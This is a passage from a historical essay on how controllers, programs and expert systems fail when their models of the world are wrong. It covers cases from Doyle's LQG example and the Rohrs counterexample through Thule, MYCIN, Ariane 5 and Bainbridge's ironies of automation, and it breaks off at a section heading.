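Random disturbances push both variables equally, and the sensor measures only x₁, with noise. Without control, any deviation grows. The number m is how strongly the command acts on the plant, and in the model, m = 1.

The designer chooses two weights. The first, q, sets how much the cost penalises deviations compared with control effort, and the second, σ, sets how strong the disturbances are compared with the sensor noise. Doyle's formulas give a controller gain f and a filter gain d:

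f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

When both weights are 60, both square roots are 8 and both gains are 10. The command is −10 times the sum of the two estimates, and the filter corrects the rate of change of each estimate by 10 times the residual.

To test stability, engineers look for motions that grow or shrink as e^(st), where t is time. The loop is stable if every possible s has a negative real part. For this controller, s must satisfy

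s⁴ + 16s³ + 66s² + [16 + 200(m − 1)]s + [1 − 100(m − 1)] = 0.

The loop can be stable only if all the coefficients are positive. The last one is positive only if m is below 1.01, so the loop becomes unstable once the plant responds more than 1 per cent more strongly than the model assumes. The one before it is positive only if m is above 0.92. Positive coefficients do not guarantee stability, and the full stability test narrows the range slightly, to between about 0.93 and 1.01. At m = 1.02, a small deviation eventually doubles about every 16 seconds, assuming time is measured in seconds.

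In general the upper limit is 1 + 1/(fd), so raising the weights can make the margin arbitrarily small. Lowering them does not help much, because as both weights approach zero the gains approach 4 and the margin approaches only 1/16, or 6.25 per cent. If the controller measured both variables directly, the system would be stable with the same gain of 10 for every m above 0.2.

The loop's behaviour exactly at the limit of 1.01 shows how the filter goes wrong. Without noise, the plant can then sit still at x₁ = 101 instead of zero. The filter's estimate of x₁ and the command are both 100. The model predicts a push of 100, but the plant receives 101. These values satisfy every equation, so nothing moves. The only evidence of trouble is a constant residual of 1, because the sensor reads 101 and the filter predicts 100. The filter's equations treat the residual as a mixture of sensor noise and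 random disturbance, and have no variable for a plant that responds too strongly.

Doyle observed that margins in this example shrink when the designer makes control effort cheap or assumes strong disturbances, although engineers often made these choices in the hope of a more robust design. His note does not show that LQG controllers are usually fragile. The example is unusual in that the same disturbance pushes both variables at once. If the designer instead assumes a very strong disturbance that enters only where the command does, the same plant regains nearly all the margin it would have with direct measurement. Doyle and Gunter Stein soon developed this into a design method. What the note refutes is the belief that optimality brings a margin with it. An engineer has to check each design separately, and a simulation that uses the design model for the plant cannot reveal the problem because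 in it m is exactly 1. (Doyle's name later became attached to a more general warning about demonstrations under ideal conditions, Doyle's catch.)

### The Rohrs counterexample

An adaptive controller measures the plant's response and corrects its own gain, which might seem to solve Doyle's problem. By about 1980 several groups had proved that certain adaptive controllers were stable, which nobody had done for the MH-96. The proofs assumed that the designer knew how many variables the plant's equations needed. Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein tested that assumption in a conference paper in 1982 and a journal article in 1985.

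Their model of the plant has one variable, the output y, whose rate of change is 2u − y. The controller has two adjustable gains. It multiplies the command signal r by one gain, c, and subtracts the output multiplied by the other, k:

u = c·r − k·y.

The controller is meant to make the output follow a reference model with a time constant of a third of a second. If the plant matches its model, c = 1.5 and k = 1 achieve this exactly. The loop is also stable for any larger k, which only makes the response faster.

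The actual plant contains something extra between the command and the output, such as an actuator that takes a moment to respond. Its own motions die away with a time constant of about 0.07 seconds, compared with one second for the part in the model. It doesn't change the steady output at all, so a slow test would not reveal it. With this addition, the equation for s becomes

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0.

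A cubic with positive coefficients is stable if the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the last one. Here 31 × 259 is 8,029, so k must be less than 17.03. The right value of k is still close to 1, so a fixed controller has a wide margin. But the adaptive controller is designed on the assumption that every positive k is safe, so its rules don't prevent k from rising past 17.

Rohrs and colleagues showed in simulations that it does rise. In some runs the command included a fast sine wave, and in others the command was constant but a small sine wave disturbed the output. The controller changes k at a rate proportional to the output times the error, where the error is the output minus the reference model's output. Suppose, in the second case, the output is on target on average but the disturbance adds a sine wave of height a. The error is then just the sine wave. Multiplying it by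 the output gives one term that averages to zero and another that is the square of the sine wave, which averages a²/2, so k keeps rising. The other gain rises with it and keeps the average output close to the target, so a person watching the average would see almost nothing wrong.

The drift also speeds up as k grows. At 16.1 radians a second, or about 2.6 cycles a second, the delays in this plant exactly reverse the feedback, so it reinforces a disturbance instead of opposing it. The loop multiplies a disturbance of that frequency by 1/(1 − k/17.03), which is 1.06 when k is 1, 2.4 when k is 10 and about 16 when k is 16. Because the rate of drift depends on the square of the sine wave's height, k rises much faster at the end than at the start. The output can look normal for a long time and then oscillate violently.

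Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the published adaptive algorithms with confidence on real plants, which always have some fast dynamics that the model omits. Karl Johan Åström replied in 1983 that the example had an understandable cause and did not discredit adaptive control as a whole. His main point was that a constant command gives information only about the plant's steady response, while the controller has two gains to set. Any pair in which c is k + 0.5 gives the right steady output, so 17.5 and 17 fit the data as well as 1.5 and 1. A command that varied slowly enough for the model to be accurate would let the controller tell these pairs apart. The fast sine wave gives information at a frequency where the model is badly wrong.

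Brian Anderson analysed a related problem in 1985. When signals carry too little information, the gains of an adaptive controller can drift until the loop goes unstable. The resulting burst of oscillation supplies the missing information and the gains recover, but then the drift begins again. Engineers proposed several remedies. A controller can stop adapting when the error is no larger than the expected noise. It can also pull its gains slowly back toward a prior estimate, an approach developed by Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotović. Or a designer can limit how large the gains can grow.

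These replies answer the strongest reading of the counterexample, since adaptive control can work if the designer accounts for the omitted dynamics. But each remedy depends on the designer's prior knowledge. Capping k at 10, for example, requires knowing that the danger begins somewhere above 10, and that threshold depends on the fast dynamics the model left out. Certification also remained difficult. Dydek (2007), in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, still names the lack of provable margins as the chief practical obstacle to adaptive control in aerospace. The standard margins apply to linear systems, and an adaptive controller is not linear while its gains are changing.

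### Robust control

Another response, robust control, was to design one fixed controller for a whole family of plants. Doyle, George Zames and many others developed this approach from the late 1970s. The designer writes down a model and a bound on its error at each frequency, then looks for a controller that works for every plant within the bound.

The basic test comes from a theorem that Zames published in 1966. Let Δ be the relative error of the model at some frequency, so that an error of 0.2 means the true response differs from the modelled one by 20 per cent. Let T be the fraction of a command at that frequency that reaches the output in the modelled loop. A loop that is stable with the model stays stable with the real plant if

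|Δ| × |T| < 1 at every frequency,

provided that the error introduces no instability of its own. The reasoning is that a disturbance caused by the model's error goes around the loop and returns smaller each time, so it dies away.

Rohrs and colleagues' plant shows how the test works with a fixed gain. The missing fast dynamics cause almost no error in slow signals, but the error reaches about 113 per cent at 16.1 radians a second. Across all frequencies, the product peaks at about 0.21 with k = 1 and about 0.87 with k = 10. The peak reaches 1 when k is about 17, close to where the loop actually becomes unstable. The designer needs only a bound on the size of the fast dynamics, and the same calculation covers every other error within that bound.

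During the 1980s engineers began using this test to design controllers. In H-infinity control, the computer searches for the controller that minimises the worst case over all frequencies. Doyle, Keith Glover, Pramod Khargonekar and Bruce Francis published practical formulas for this in 1989. In 1982 Doyle had introduced the structured singular value for plants with several separate uncertainties, such as an uncertain weight and an uncertain actuator. Treating these as one large error would force the designer to guard against combinations that cannot occur.

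Robust control solved part of the problem. An engineer could now specify in advance how wrong the model might be, and either find a controller guaranteed to tolerate that much error or learn that the method could not guarantee one. Allowing for more error usually makes the response slower. In the modelled part of the plant, raising k from 1 to 10 shortens the time constant from a third of a second to about a twentieth, but a designer who is unsure of the fast dynamics has to give up some of that speed.

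The guarantee also holds only within the bound, so if a designer allows for a 30 per cent loss of control effectiveness and the aircraft loses 80 per cent, the theorem gives no assurance. The basic version of the test assumes a linear plant, whereas the X-15's tail reached the maximum speed at which it could move, a nonlinear effect. Most importantly, a fixed robust controller tolerates a wrong model within the bound but does not measure whether the plant is still within it, so the controller may go on in the same way after the plant has moved outside it.

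### Alarms based on residuals

A controller can detect a change in the plant by monitoring residuals. In 1971 Raman Mehra and John Peschon proposed using the residuals of a Kalman filter to detect faults. If the model is right, the residuals scatter around zero with a known spread, and each is independent of the ones before. A persistent offset, an unusual spread or a pattern over time is evidence that something in the model is wrong. The constant residual of 1 in Doyle's example at the limit of stability would be such a sign.

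It is hard to decide how large a residual should be before it triggers an alarm. A common threshold is three standard deviations (three sigma). With ideal Gaussian noise and a correct model, 0.27 per cent of residuals exceed it in either direction. At ten samples a second, or 36,000 an hour, that produces about 97 false alarms an hour. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones. The table assumes ten independent samples a second and a mismatch that shifts the residual by a constant amount.

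| Alarm threshold | False alarms | Average time to detect a shift of 1 sigma | Average time to detect a shift of 2 sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 97 an hour | 4.4 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 4 sigma | 2.3 an hour | 74 seconds | 4.4 seconds |
| 5 sigma | one in 2 days | 53 minutes | 74 seconds |

Adams's X-15 broke up only 53 seconds after he first reported a spin.

Averaging improves the trade-off between false alarms and missed faults. The average of 100 independent residuals has a tenth of the spread of one, so a shift of 1 sigma stands out after ten seconds. But a sudden fault may cause damage within those ten seconds, and if the noise is not independent from one sample to the next, the average is less reliable than this calculation implies. The threshold also depends on an assumed level of noise. If the true spread is 20 per cent larger than the designer thought, a three-sigma alarm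 becomes a 2.5-sigma alarm and gives about 450 false alarms an hour. Designers of out-of-distribution detection for learned systems later faced a similar trade-off.

Some mismatches produce little or no residual. A filter with a high gain follows its sensor closely, so if the sensor drifts slowly, the estimate drifts with it and the residual stays small. In Doyle's example, the plant was 101 units from its target, but the residual was only 1. An engineer can design a filter to make residuals more sensitive to a particular fault, but only after anticipating that fault.

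Even when a discrepancy is clear, the right response depends on its cause, which may be a failed sensor, a damaged plant or an unusual gust. In the X-15 accident, according to Barshi and colleagues, the altitude and velocity transmitted by the aircraft began to differ from the radar measurements one minute after launch, and a ground controller noticed this equivalent of a residual. Over the next two and a half minutes, ground control continued to tell Adams that he was on track and looking good.

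### Model invalidation

Robust control requires a model with bounds on its errors, and a residual test requires an assumed noise level. Engineers usually set these numbers by a mix of measurement and judgment. In 1992 Roy Smith and John Doyle published a method for testing them against data on the plant's response at different frequencies, and in 1994 Kameshwar Poolla and colleagues published one that directly uses a record of inputs and outputs over time.

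Both methods test whether any plant in the permitted family, together with any noise within the permitted limits, could have produced the record. If none could, the data refute the model along with its bounds. For some kinds of uncertainty, a computer can run this test exactly, because it reduces to an optimisation problem that can be solved efficiently.

In an invented example, a valve should deliver one unit of flow per unit of command. Under the model, the true figure may differ from this by up to 10 per cent but must stay constant, and each measurement may be wrong by up to 0.5. An engineer commands 10 and measures 11.3, so the true flow was between 10.8 and 11.8, and the valve delivers at least 8 per cent too much. The engineer then commands 20 and measures 20.9, so the flow was between 20.4 and 21.4, and the valve delivers between 2 and 7 per cent too much. Each measurement is consistent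 with the model on its own, but together they refute it, because no constant figure fits both.

The engineer now has to decide what to change, because the test does not determine it. If the measurements may be wrong by 1.0 instead of 0.5, the first result allows an excess of 3 per cent or more and the second allows up to 9.5 per cent, so the model is consistent with both. The valve may instead behave differently at high flow, and then the wider noise bound hides the model's error. With wide enough bounds a model can pass any test, but a controller designed for such bounds may be too cautious to be useful.

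A more basic limitation is that data can refute a model but never confirm it, because a record covers only the conditions in which it was made. This is why Smith, Doyle, Poolla and others preferred to speak of invalidating models. If the valve sticks at commands above 50, a thousand tests below 50 will not reveal it. The third X-15 had flown 64 times before the accident, but never to high altitude with the wingtip probe running, so no record from those flights could have refuted the assumption that the probe's motor would not disturb the electrical supply.

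## Programs and expert systems built on false assumptions, 1960 to 1999

The designers of a flight controller could write their main assumptions about the aircraft in a few equations, but a large computer program contains thousands of assumptions, most of which its programmers never write down. From 1960 onward, false alarms and accidents revealed some of them. Computer scientists hoped to catch the rest by mathematical proof or by giving programs more knowledge, but in practice they often relied on the user.

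### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up its own signals returning from the rising moon and reported them as a massive Soviet missile attack on the United States. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, gives the report's stated certainty as 99.9 per cent.

According to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, quoted in Ahuja's *Man and Machine* (2013), engineers had designed the radar to detect objects up to 3,000 miles (4,800 kilometres) away and had not allowed for echoes from the moon, which the system interpreted as many separate objects. A radar finds an object's distance by timing the echo of a pulse. An echo from 4,800 kilometres returns after about 0.03 seconds, and one from the moon after about 2.6 seconds. If the radar sent a pulse every 0.04 seconds, it would send another 64 pulses before the moon's echo arrived,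 and a program that matched each echo with the latest pulse would place the moon within 6,000 kilometres.

A program can calculate a figure such as 99.9 per cent only by comparing the explanations it contains. If these are missiles and random noise, it will conclude that a strong and persistent signal is almost certainly missiles. Adding the moon to the list would change the answer, but radar readings cannot add a new explanation to the program.

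The officers on duty knew that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting and that the warning system had been operating for only four days. Their map should also have shown ellipses closing in on the missiles' targets, but none appeared. In MacKenzie's account, the deputy commander, Roy Slemon, decided that an attack was very unlikely. The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, credits a hastily convened conference with that judgment. A program could have checked for the missing ellipses, which were a discrepancy within the system, but the system did not represent Khrushchev's whereabouts at all.

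According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, a false alarm in 1980 had a simpler cause: a faulty computer chip made the displays show random numbers of attacking missiles. The numbers at different command posts did not always agree, and when officers reviewed the raw sensor data, they found no launches. That check would have been less useful at Thule, because the moon's echo really was in the radar data.

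### Sunlight on clouds

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was monitoring the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites from a bunker near Moscow. Weggemans (2025), in *Computer says no*, describes how the system reported one American missile and then four more, double-checked the data and displayed the words "high reliability". Real missiles would have arrived within 20 minutes. Petrov told his superior that the system had malfunctioned, and 23 minutes later he knew he was right. The satellite had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds over North Dakota.

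The designers had tried to avoid this kind of error. PBS notes that the Soviet Union chose a different way to detect launches than the United States did. Soviet satellites watched the edge of the Earth at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space instead of bright ground and cloud. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the clouds and a satellite could line up so that the cloud tops reflected sunlight into the sensor. Double-checking the data could not help much, because the check relied on the same assumption about what caused the bright spots.

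In later interviews, Petrov said he had expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles and did not fully trust such a new system. Neither reason could have come from the satellite data. However, he also called his decision a 50-50 guess, so the episode is weak evidence that people reliably detect such errors. The same reasoning would have misled him if a real attack had begun with five missiles.

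### What a correctness proof covers

Smith told the moonrise story in a paper for a physicians' congress on preventing nuclear war. The United States was then planning a missile defence that would need an estimated ten million lines of code. The Defense Department was also funding research on program verification, which uses mathematics to prove programs correct. Researchers could verify programs of up to several hundred lines. Smith argued that even if they could verify programs of any size, a proof would probably not have revealed the moonrise problem.

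A correctness proof compares a program, which lists the steps a computer must take, with a specification, which describes the result it should produce. One of Smith's examples is a program that splits a number C into two factors. The specification asks for numbers A and B such that A × B = C. A program that always answers 1 and C provably meets it, but a user who enters 14 and hopes for 2 and 7 gets 1 and 14. If the specification also rules out 1 as a factor, a program can still meet it by answering −1 and −14. Smith wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency", because the proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree.

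The factoring program fails because its specification does not express what the user wants, much like the order to Wiener's bottle factory. Smith's main argument, however, is about the model of the world that programmers use to write both the program and the specification. The model has to leave out most of the world to be useful. For example, some traffic lights detect vehicles by the metal in them, and a bicycle may not contain enough iron to change the signal. Smith once saw cross traffic get a green light while a tractor was only halfway across a junction, because the lights were timed for faster vehicles. In both cases the program can match its specification perfectly. Smith held that computer science had a precise theory of how programs relate to models but no theory of how models relate to the world, although systems commonly fail because their models do not fit the world.

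A longer specification does not remove the difficulty. Smith imagines ordering refrigerators from a supplier under a contract that sets a temperature between 3 and 6 °C, a maximum power and a price. The contract does not forbid a refrigerator that flings projectiles when someone opens the door. It also doesn't restrict how the refrigerator is used, so a customer who runs a toaster inside it could complain that it doesn't meet its specification. People cope with such contracts because they interpret them with common sense.

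Simulation does not test the model either, because programmers build the simulated world from it. Only experience in real conditions tests it, and a missile defence could not get that experience before a war. Smith did not think putting a person in charge would be enough. He found a person deciding on a nuclear strike within seconds about as alarming as a machine doing so, and suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

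In *Limiting Program Verification*, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin (1996) replied that almost everyone working on verification already accepted that a proof does not guarantee what people intend. He also argued that Smith's conclusion was too sweeping. When a chip has to do arithmetic, for instance, the specification describes mathematics itself, so there is little room for a gap between model and world. Where people are involved, the specification can state that if the operator follows the procedures, the system will behave in a certain way. The proof is then as rigorous as any other, and engineers can investigate separately whether the operator follows the procedures.

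That answer is useful because it tells engineers where to look. At Thule the condition might have been "if every echo comes from an object within range", and a reviewer who saw it written down might have thought of the moon. Smith grants that attempting a proof often uncovers mistakes, because it forces people to state their model. But people can only write down the conditions they think of.

### The qualification problem

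In 1958 John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a program with common sense, which would represent its knowledge as sentences of logic and deduce what to do. His paper *Circumscription* (1980) describes an obstacle that he calls the qualification problem. A rule for crossing a river by rowboat has to require oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Adding further conditions makes the rule almost impossible to apply, and anyone can still think of another.

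McCarthy's solution, which he called circumscription, was to let the program jump to conclusions according to a fixed rule. Given the statement that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, the program assumes that nothing prevents the crossing except what its facts force it to accept. Formally, it considers all the situations consistent with its facts, keeps those in which the set of obstacles cannot be made any smaller, and draws the conclusions that hold in all of the situations it kept.

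If the facts include no obstacle, the smallest set is empty and the program concludes that the boat is usable. If it is then given the fact that the boat has a leak, and has a rule that leaks prevent crossings, it withdraws the conclusion. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because a conclusion that follows from a set of statements still follows when someone adds another. Logicians call reasoning nonmonotonic when adding facts can remove conclusions.

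McCarthy applies the same method to a robot that stacks blocks. After the robot moves block x onto block y, x is on y unless something prevented the move. The obstacles on the program's list are that x or y is not a block, that another block is on top of one of them, and that x is too heavy. If someone has glued x to the table, the program still concludes that the move will succeed, because glue is not on the list.

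McCarthy acknowledged this limitation, writing that the conclusion is correct only if the program has considered all the relevant facts. A puzzle maker can promise that there is no hidden bridge or leaky boat, but at a real river the same conclusion is only a hypothesis. A cautious program might look for more facts before acting, but it would still need some way to recognise which facts matter.

He did not expect probabilities to solve the problem. People usually settle on the normal interpretation before they consider that a sea monster might swallow the boat, so they have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. The moon at Thule was another possibility people had not considered.

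Circumscription also had a technical weakness. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a story in which someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots at a man called Fred. Under circumscription, things are assumed to stay as they are, with as few exceptions as possible. In the intended version the gun stays loaded and the one exception is Fred's death. In another version the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, which is also one exception, and Fred survives. The simplest form of circumscription allows both versions. Logicians later found ways to rule out the unwanted one, but these were methods for reasoning from the stated facts and could not supply missing ones.

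### MYCIN and the cholera patient

Expert systems, which became popular in the 1980s, avoided much of this difficulty by keeping to narrow subjects. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Physicians answered its questions about the patient's symptoms and laboratory results, and the program applied its rules to the answers to recommend antibiotics.

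MYCIN did well within its subject. In a comparison on ten cases of meningitis, published by Victor Yu and colleagues in 1979, eight outside specialists judged treatments without knowing who or what had proposed them. They rated 65 per cent of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for individual specialists on the Stanford faculty. The test did not measure how MYCIN would perform on patients with other diseases.

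McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, reports that MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else when a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. The diarrhoea also needs treatment, because the loss of fluid can be fatal.

McCarthy traced the problem to MYCIN's variables, which could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not illness or death. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the same lecture, he added that MYCIN did not predict what its treatments would do. Its designers could leave prediction out because the doctors who supplied the rules had already considered the effects of each treatment in the usual cases. Representing the cholera patient properly would have required describing two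 simultaneous processes, the drug killing the bacteria and the body losing fluid. He called finding a convenient way to express such knowledge a major unsolved problem.

MYCIN could detect one kind of mismatch. If a user entered a bacterium outside its vocabulary, such as the newly discovered cause of Legionnaires' disease, it returned "unrecognized response". It recognised the name of cholera, however, and went ahead. The vocabulary check caught unfamiliar words, but not familiar words used in situations that the rules did not fit. Ahuja retells another of McCarthy's experiments, in which McCarthy described a male patient who had undergone amniocentesis, a test done during pregnancy. MYCIN accepted both facts because it had no rule connecting them.

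McCarthy used the word "brittle" for programs that are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually do not recognise their own limitations. He was careful not to exaggerate the danger, since MYCIN was not in routine use and he expected a physician to know to treat the diarrhoea. In a discussion printed with *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of the lecture, an audience member proposed that a patient is safe only if at least two of the program, the physician and the patient have common sense. McCarthy answered that the physician was supposed to supply it, and that it was unclear whether MYCIN needed it too.

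### The user as a filter

Physicians could catch the bad advice only if they could tell good answers from bad ones, and in 1985 Woods noted in *Cognitive Technologies* that researchers knew very little about how well people could do this. Woods also observed that designers often left the user of an expert system to gather data for the machine and filter out its poor answers. The user was responsible for the outcome but could only accept or reject what the machine proposed.

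An invented example shows that a human filter can make matters worse. A program gives the right diagnosis in 90 cases out of 100. Its user corrects half of the ten wrong diagnoses, but also rejects one in ten of the right ones and substitutes a wrong one. Together they get 81 + 5 = 86 right, which is four fewer than the program alone. Even a user who corrected all ten errors would raise the total only to 91. (The count treats all errors as equal. If one of the corrected errors would have killed a patient, the user may be worth having anyway.)

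In *Human Interaction with an "Intelligent" Machine* (1987), Emilie Roth, Kevin Bennett and Woods observed technicians using an expert system to find faults in an electromechanical device. The system selected the tests, and the technician carried them out and entered the results. This arrangement works if each session goes as the designers expected, but the sessions often did not. Instructions were incomplete, technicians made slips, and the device was sometimes in a condition the system had no rules for.

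The system had no independent information about the device, so it could not distinguish a mistaken entry from a genuine symptom. Technicians who only followed instructions tended to go wrong when the system did. More successful technicians formed their own ideas about the fault and guided the system back to a useful line of inquiry. The study was small and covered only one system, but it casts doubt on the idea that a user can supply common sense and leave the expertise to the machine. The technicians needed knowledge of the device to notice that the system had gone wrong. Clancey (1989), in *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling*, also points out that people who answer a program's questions have to interpret them, and that their interpretation changes the link between the program and the world.

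Expertise is not always enough either. In 1994 Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy published an experiment comparing three versions of a computer aid for professional flight planners, who used it to reroute aircraft around bad weather. With the simplest version, the planner sketched a route on a map and the computer calculated its consequences, such as fuel use. The second version could also search for a route within limits the planner set, for example on turbulence. The most automated version proposed a route without being asked.

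In one scenario the computer proposed a poor route because its program did not allow for uncertainty in the weather forecast. Planners chose that route more often when the computer proposed it than when they planned their own, even though they could see the weather information. In a further paper on brittleness, in 1997, the same researchers argued that an early suggestion changes how people examine the evidence, by drawing their attention to the data that bear on the suggested plan. If so, users are less likely to catch an error when they see the machine's answer before forming a view, and their chance of catching one is not fixed as it was in the example of the 100 diagnoses. This supports one of Woods's proposals of 1985, that programs should criticise the user's plan and warn of side effects instead of offering a finished solution.

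### Cyc and the hope of more knowledge

Other researchers thought programs were brittle because they knew too little. In the same issue of *AI Magazine* as Woods's article, Douglas Lenat, Mayank Prakash and Mary Shepherd presented Cyc, a project that had begun in Texas in 1984. Lenat's team planned to write down in logic the everyday knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it. An expert system that met a case outside its own rules could fall back on this general knowledge. For example, a medical program might work out that a male patient cannot have had a test for pregnant women, and that killing bacteria does not help a patient who has already died.

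In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By 2017 it held about 24.5 million rules and assertions and had taken well over 1,000 person-years. Businesses and government agencies found uses for it, but it did not become the general cure for brittleness its founders hoped for.

Adding knowledge to a program fixes particular failures. One rule about fluid loss would have improved MYCIN's advice on cholera. But the people adding the rules have to notice that something is missing, and the cholera rule would not help with the next omission.

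Lenat's team divided Cyc's everyday statements into contexts called microtheories because the statements would contradict each other if the program took them all as true everywhere. Dracula is a vampire in a microtheory about fiction, but there are no vampires in one about the real world. The program can reason consistently within each context, but someone or something still has to select the context that fits the situation. If that choice is wrong, Cyc applies all its common sense in the wrong context. Clancey made a more general objection in 1989, arguing that a program's descriptions embody the designer's preconceptions about what exists and what matters, however engineers store or compile them.

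### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. One routine aligned the instruments before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of the flight, so that engineers could restart the countdown quickly after a late interruption. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it rather than alter software that worked.

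The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Programmers had identified seven conversions that might overflow and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to save computing time, reasoning that the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was true on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast, so a value that had used only a quarter of its range on Ariane 4 could overflow.

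When the conversion failed, the unit shut down as specified. Its designers had been thinking of random hardware faults, for which it makes sense to stop the faulty unit and switch to a backup. But the backup ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason, a common-mode failure. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight measurements. The computer swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces began to tear it apart.

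The specification for the inertial system did not include Ariane 5's flight path, and in the full-system tests engineers replaced the real unit with a simulation. Those tests therefore had the weakness Smith described in 1985. But the case also supports Ladkin. To prove that the conversion could not overflow, an engineer would have had to state a maximum horizontal velocity as a condition. Anyone who compared that figure with the planned flight would have seen that it was too low. The programmers had reasoned about the limit, but the board found no reference to their justification in the source code.

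### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander sent no data during its descent on 3 December 1999, so the accepted explanation for its loss is an inference. A review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory judged a false touchdown signal the most probable cause. The board relied mainly on tests of a similar lander, whose legs produced false touchdown signals as they opened.

The legs were due to open at about 1,500 metres, and the program was not supposed to act on a touchdown signal until the lander was 40 metres up. But it was already reading the sensors when the legs opened. If two readings in a row showed contact, it stored the result and did not clear it. At 40 metres it would have read the stored value and shut off the engines.

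Unlike the engineers at Thule, these engineers knew beforehand that their sensors could give a false signal, in this case when the legs opened. A requirement for the whole spacecraft prohibited using the sensor data too early. But the more detailed software requirements did not mention the false signals, so the programmers had no reason to think that an old reading might be wrong. Someone could still have proved that the program met those software requirements.

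A test could also have revealed the fault. Engineers tested the legs opening on the actual lander, but the touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly, so the false signal did not appear. They corrected the wiring and retested the sensors, but did not repeat the leg test.

The lander's computer also had data showing that the lander was still in flight. The program began to act on the touchdown value because the radar measured an altitude of 40 metres. That altitude contradicted the touchdown value, but no rule compared the two. Clearing the stored value at 40 metres would have prevented the error even without a comparison.

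## Human supervisors and cockpit automation, 1980 to 2006

Mars Polar Lander had no crew to notice that it was still in the air, but on an aircraft or in a chemical plant, designers can rely on a person to notice when the automation has gone wrong. In this arrangement, which engineers call supervisory control, the machine does the work while a person monitors it and steps in when needed. By 1980 computers were taking over more of the flying on airliners, and psychologists had begun to ask whether the people monitoring them could do what the designers expected.

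### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automation gives operators a task that is possible only for someone who is already controlling the process. Designers often automate because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they cannot automate, including watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from automation requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, whereas a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. The skill fades without use, so someone who has watched an automated plant for years may have become a beginner again. He has to wait for the result of each action before he takes the next. If the plant responds oddly, he can't easily tell whether something is wrong with it or whether he misjudged the action. He also usually has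 to take over when the process is behaving abnormally, which makes the task harder.

Operators also need knowledge that comes from doing the work. Bainbridge doubts that people remember much classroom teaching about a process unless they can practise on it. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have. Operators also need time to learn what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator who has to respond to a sudden alarm does not have that time.

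Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can monitor a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers therefore need automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Operators also cannot check fully specified decisions one by one as a computer makes them, because the computer is faster than a person and can take more variables into account. They can judge only whether the decisions seem acceptable. If the designers installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgment should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

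This argument is convincing about checking a computer's calculations, but less so about checking its assumptions. The person in the room at 35 °C can tell that something is wrong without repeating the heater's arithmetic, and the officers at Thule doubted the missile warning without analysing the radar signals. But people need some knowledge of the process to recognise a false assumption, and operators lose much of it when they no longer control the process themselves.

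Better automation gives operators less practice at taking over. If a plant needs a manual takeover once in ten years and five crews share the shifts, each crew will face one about every 50 years, which is longer than a career. Bainbridge therefore suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast trouble develops. If operators have several minutes, they can work out what is happening and shut the plant down by hand. If they have less time, they may be able to gain more by using responses practised on a realistic simulator. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the plant. She also recommends that operators control the process by hand for a short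 period in each shift. Simulators can replace some of this practice but cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training for unknown faults has to teach general strategies.

Bainbridge thought automation could sometimes help. She cited experiments by Arye Ephrath and Laurence Young in which people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy simulated cockpit.

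She also drew on a 1980 article about airliners by Renwick Curry and the psychologist Earl Wiener, not to be confused with Norbert. They criticised the common practice of dividing work between people and machines by listing what each does best, because such lists ignore how the two will work together. They also found that people made the same kinds of mistakes in setting up automatic equipment as in manual work when they got too little feedback. Failures are harder to notice when equipment's performance declines gradually than when it breaks down suddenly, although gradual decline sounds safer, so Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

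### Norman's case for better feedback

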